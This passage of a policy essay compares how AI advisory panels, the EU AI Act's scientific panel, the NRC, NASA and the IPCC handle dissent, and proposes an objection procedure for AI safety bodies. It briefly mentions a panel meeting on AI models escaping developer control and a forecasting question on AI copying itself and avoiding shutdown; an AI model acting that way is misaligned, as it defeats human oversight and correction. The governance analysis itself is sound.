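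A script can run without errors and still be wrong. With an agent, a critic can try hundreds of ways of analyzing the same data and publish only the one that makes a result disappear. *Replication reflections*, a set of slides on reanalysis, calls this "negative fishing" and proposes that critics justify a new analysis on grounds that don't depend on its result. Critics could also publish a log of everything the agent tried, so readers could see whether the damaging analysis was one of three or one of 300.

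If objections came with scripts, a journal could rerun each script automatically before a person read the objection, and return the objections whose scripts fail. That would remove many faulty objections with little effort. People would then have to judge the rest, including whether it is an error to assume that shareholders pay all of the corporate tax.

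## How expert panels and regulators record dissent

A script can show that a figure is wrong, but the panels that advise governments on AI mostly face questions that can't be settled this way, such as how likely companies are to lose control of their models. Panel members often disagree, and each panel's rules determine how many of them must share a view before that view has any effect. The number ranges from one to 31.

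### Three panels on AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by about 30 governments and international organizations comments on drafts. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair first tries to bring the panel to a consensus and decides the wording if that fails. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

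A single member can therefore get a correct objection into print, but no number of members can change the text against the chair's wishes, and nobody has to answer a footnote. Only advisory panel members have this right, not outside reviewers. The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report and meant to review them before later ones. Its summary of the procedures, updated in July 2025, still provides for dissenting views. In the second report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the advisory panel's role as "technical feedback only".

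Objections can also change a report without being recorded in a footnote. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ireland objected that early drafts neglected AI's impact on human rights, and the writing team addressed this in later versions. This objection was fairly easy to accept because Ireland asked for an addition and didn't contradict anything. A footnote also can't record the views of a country that leaves. The United States backed the first report but not the second, and no American appears to sit on the second report's advisory panel.

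The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for co-chairs and working groups but not for votes, a test of consensus or a right to dissent. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's leaders now have to write its procedures themselves.

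The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026, four months after it first met. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) carries only a general disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer keeps dissenters from seeming to agree with everything, but readers can't tell which points anyone doubted, or whether one member or 19 had doubts. Nineteen dissenters might be enough to rule out a broad consensus, but no one has specified a threshold.

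In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the panel for smoothing over disagreement. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority positions, and its records of deliberation. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so they aren't hostile to it. The panel still has time to make these changes before its first full report, due in 2027.

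Three months before governments created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed letting a separate advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the panel's annual report. The council could also amend the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each change. The footnotes would give a minority on the council a way to record its dissent, but with the power to amend, a council designed to supply political legitimacy could rewrite a finding on which all the scientists agreed.

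### Thresholds in the EU's panel

The EU's scientific panel has the most detailed rules of the three. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model or placing its developer under stricter obligations.

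The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets different thresholds for different actions:

- One member can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission.
- Three members can ask for a public hearing with outside parties, but the chair decides whether to pursue it.
- Twenty members, or one-third, can authorize a request for information from a company. The request has to come from the rapporteur, the member appointed to lead the task in question.
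- Thirty-one members, a simple majority, can issue an alert.

A single member who is right can therefore draft a warning but not send it. If a third of the members are right, they can try to get evidence that would persuade the others, but only if the rapporteur is willing. A group of 29 has no more power than a group of 20, and even 30 members could not issue an alert. The AI Office can also refuse the request for information, or close an alert without acting on it.

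Suppose each member independently has a 40% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous, the same rates as in the earlier example of specialists judging a criticism of a proof. A majority of at least 31 members would recognize a dangerous model only about 4% of the time, but at least 20 members, or one-third, would do so 88% of the time. At least 20 would wrongly judge a harmless model dangerous about once in a million cases. A majority rule would therefore miss nearly every real danger while preventing almost no more false alarms than a one-third rule.

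If a harmless model would alarm 25% of members, though, at least 20 of the 60 would agree on a false alarm about 9% of the time. Members also talk to one another, so their opinions aren't independent and the real odds are less extreme. There is a reasonable case for requiring a majority before a step that could cost a company a great deal, but it is much harder to justify requiring one before telling the public that 29 of 60 experts are worried.

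The regulation does not provide for minority opinions. Any right to publish one would have to come from the panel's own rules of procedure, which the members adopt by majority and in agreement with a secretariat run partly by the AI Office. The rules must be public and may include a silence procedure, in which members who say nothing by a deadline usually count as agreeing. A single objector can therefore often force a discussion, but members who stay silent to avoid conflict add to the apparent consensus.

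Informal influence may matter more than the thresholds. After a special meeting in October 2026 about AI models escaping their developers' control, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Because these were the office's own requests, they presumably did not need the support of 20 members. A single member could get a question answered this way, but only if the office agreed to ask it.

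### Older bodies that hear a lone dissenter

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, a single employee can start a formal review. Under the agency's Management Directive 10.159, an employee who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion", normally after trying to settle the matter informally. A manager then appoints a small review panel that includes someone from a list the employee suggests. The panel writes a report, and a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal the decision and can also ask the agency to publish the file.

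In the 1990s, Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued that the agency was underestimating the danger of cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001, about a decade after he first raised the issue, the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety reported that several of his concerns had merit, although it did not reject the agency's general approach.

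In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant was violating its license because its operator had not shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. Reviewers disagreed with him, and the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal in 2014. No large earthquake has tested the plant since, and the dispute was partly about which earthquake standard the license required. The agency gave Peck reasons for its decision, but it was judging a dispute over its own position.

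NASA introduced its formal dissent process after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had wanted pictures of the damaged wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. Investigators found that one engineer, Rodney Rocha, had written a strongly worded email about this and never sent it. Under NASA's current rules, staff who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they file a dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take it to the next level of management. A dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

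Joint writing is useful in this process because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about how much risk to accept. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery. They feared that foam might break away from parts of the fuel tank, as it had with Columbia. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their reasons in writing but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, and NASA later redesigned those parts of the tank. The safe return doesn't prove them wrong, because they objected to the risk and did not predict a disaster.

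The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, lets people who say they have relevant expertise register as reviewers, and the authors have to answer every comment in writing. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. Its 2021 volume on the physical science drew 78,007 comments from experts and governments. If governments can't agree on a report, the IPCC's principles require their differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded.

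The IPCC's process gives critics the most access, but the quality of a written answer depends on the author who writes it. The error about the Himalayan glaciers survived review even though the authors had answered the reviewers who questioned it. Afterward, the IPCC gave more responsibility to its review editors, who check that authors take comments seriously.

| Body | Correct minority of one | Correct third | Correct minority of just under half |
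|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | May add a footnote or appendix | The same | The same |
| UN panel | No set procedure | No set procedure | No set procedure, but might deny that a broad consensus exists |
| EU panel | May draft an alert | May also back a request for company information | Still can't issue an alert |
| NRC | Formal review, written decision and appeal | The same | The same |
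| NASA | Review by higher management, up to the administrator | The same | The same |
| IPCC | Written answer from the authors | The same | The same |

The NRC, NASA and the IPCC require someone to respond even to a single critic, so the critic's arguments matter more than the number of supporters. The International AI Safety Report lets dissenters publish but does not require anyone to respond, and the EU panel's rules guarantee neither publication nor a response to a member without allies. The NRC and NASA processes are for staff, so an outsider with a valid objection to a reactor design has to use other channels.

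### Channels inside AI companies

AI companies' own channels mostly handle reports of danger or misconduct, not technical disagreements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. The relevant requirement is that companies promote a "healthy risk culture". They must also say who is responsible for overseeing risks and give those people enough resources.

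California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI developers to let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously. Developers must update the employee each month on any investigation and inform the company's directors every quarter. Anthropic had already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy.

These rules help people speak, which is the second of the five steps between noticing an error and correcting it, but they do less for uptake. An engineer who thinks a company has misread a safety test may have no breach of policy to report, and the law doesn't entitle that engineer to reviewers from outside the team, a reasoned answer or publication. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but the NRC also handles confidential information and can publish a file with the sensitive parts removed.

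### Experiments on dissent in groups

Governments appoint experts from different fields to panels so that they can combine what they know, but groups are bad at this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best. When every student read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups chose that candidate. The students could have found the right answer by sharing what they had read, but they mostly discussed information they all had.

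In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of groups whose members held different pieces of information. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members each had all of it.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups made better decisions when their members initially disagreed. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all initially favored the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even if no member favored the right candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did better still if one member favored the right candidate from the start.

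The timing of dissent therefore matters as well as the right to dissent. A footnote added to a nearly finished report can inform readers, but it comes too late to improve the panel's discussion. A panel that collected each member's view in writing before the first meeting would learn of any disagreement early. None of these experiments used experts judging a question in their own field, and each had a correct answer that the group could reach from the information it had. Panels on AI risk often can't reach a correct answer from the information they have.

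A panel whose members all agree could appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others included someone assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate did. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

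Like Nemeth's later work on brainstorming, this evidence is about ideas rather than errors caught. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on business decisions also found that using a devil's advocate produced better decisions than following an expert's recommendation. Assigned criticism therefore seems better than none. A colleague assigned to dissent will probably be more polite than a real dissenter, but a panel gains little by silencing the real dissenter and asking a colleague to play the part.

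### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton reported that people's daily happiness stops rising once their income reaches about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. He and Kahneman then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and concluded in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among the unhappiest fifth. Each side had been partly right, which a debate over who had made a mistake might never have shown.

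The method has been less successful with AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 22 people who spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other.

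The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, with the skeptics at 30% and the concerned at 40%.

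The institute later checked short-term forecasts from a similar tournament it ran in 2022. The skilled forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the speed of progress, though the specialists somewhat less so. This doesn't settle who is right about catastrophe, since a capable AI isn't necessarily dangerous.

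These participants were civil, well informed and paid to understand one another, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. A panel with such a split can't expect more courtesy or more meetings to produce a consensus. Averaging the two figures would give about 10%, which neither group believed. A government would learn much more if the panel published both figures with the reasons for each.

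### A procedure for an AI safety body

The following procedure could suit a scientific panel or a government institute that publishes findings about AI models. It draws on practices of the bodies above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Open intake.** Anyone may submit an objection, under a pseudonym if necessary. The form asks which claim is wrong and why.
2. **Checkability test.** Staff ask only whether a reader could check the objection, using a calculation, a document, a script or an argument from a stated assumption. They return failures with a reason, and the critic may try once more.
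3. **Written reply.** Someone who did not write the disputed claim answers within 60 days. The answer accepts the objection, rejects it with reasons, or explains what evidence would settle it.
4. **Separate handling of conduct.** Another member of staff deals with insults and harassment and has no power to close an objection.
5. **Random checks.** Each year, readers who don't know the screeners' decisions review a sample of the rejected objections.
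6. **Published dissent.** Members record their views before the first discussion. Anyone who still disagrees at the end may publish up to 500 words with the report, and the majority publishes an answer.

Accepting objections from anyone exposes a panel or regulator to lobbying. A company that dislikes a finding could pay 50 consultants to object to it, or have AI write the objections. Staff can limit the damage by merging objections that make the same argument and answering it once. The form can also ask who paid for the work, and the body can publish the answer without rejecting objections because of it. Refusing outside objections wouldn't keep companies out, since by Oweke's count four of the UN panel's 40 experts work mainly for large US technology firms. United Nations University (2025) recommends that such bodies draw on the private sector and on local knowledge while guarding against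 conflicts of interest.

The checkability test favors critics who have data, and those with data on AI models are mostly the companies. It could also exclude broad objections like the aerosol scientists' case about COVID-19. To reduce both problems, critics could meet the test by naming a document that the company holds and explaining what it would show. A body with legal powers could then demand the document. Any three members could also admit an objection that had failed the test, whether or not they agreed with it.

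Written replies take most of the staff time. In the earlier example, 275 of 2,000 objections a year pass a checkability screen. If each takes 5 hours to read and 3 to answer, that is 2,200 hours. Spending ten minutes on each incoming objection adds about 330 hours, and a random check of 200 rejections adds 1,000. The total is a little over 3,500 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so this would take about 5% of their time. That is manageable, but a body of five people would have to restrict the process to its most important findings.

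Staff under pressure will also write empty replies. The IPCC's authors answered comments on the glacier passage by promising revisions that they didn't always make. A second person should therefore check each promise against the final text before publication.

Separating conduct from content need not reward rudeness, because the body can still punish the critic. It can bar an abusive person from meetings, require all further contact in writing, or report threats to the police while a reviewer reads a version of the criticism with the insults removed. Accusations of fraud are part of the content, so staff should pass them to whoever investigates misconduct and not delete them as insults.

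If the screen is good, the random checks will cost more than they save, as in the earlier example. But the body can't know its screen is good until it checks, and an overlooked error about a dangerous model could do far more harm than the errors in that example. After a few years of good results, it could do fewer random checks.

Panels are most reluctant to publish dissent, because they want governments to hear a clear message. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes a US panel of geneticists in the 1950s whose members gave widely different estimates of the genetic damage that radiation would cause. They left the figures out of their report, partly because they feared that the spread would undermine public confidence in their advice to limit exposure. Their worry was reasonable, because opponents of regulation could have quoted the lowest figure,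 just as the physicists in Oreskes and Conway's book exploited doubts about later dangers.

The number of dissenters should therefore appear beside each dissent, so that nobody can present one member of 60 as half the panel. Dissenters should also state what evidence would change their minds, which would make it easier to spot those whom nothing could persuade. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee votes, and Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that minority votes helped predict later changes in the rate. Traders who follow these votes are more sophisticated than most readers of a report on AI, so the example doesn't prove that the public would interpret published dissent as well.

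Warnings about immediate danger need one more rule, which would let a third of a panel's members issue a minority alert. In a panel like the EU's, that would take 20 members. The regulator would have to answer the alert in writing within two weeks, the time the AI Office already has to process an ordinary alert, but would not have to act against the company. The panel could publish the alert and the answer after removing trade secrets. Companies would correctly object that even an alert with no legal effect could move their share price. But the 20 members would have to sign their names, and a few alerts that came to nothing would damage their credibility with the regulator and their colleagues.
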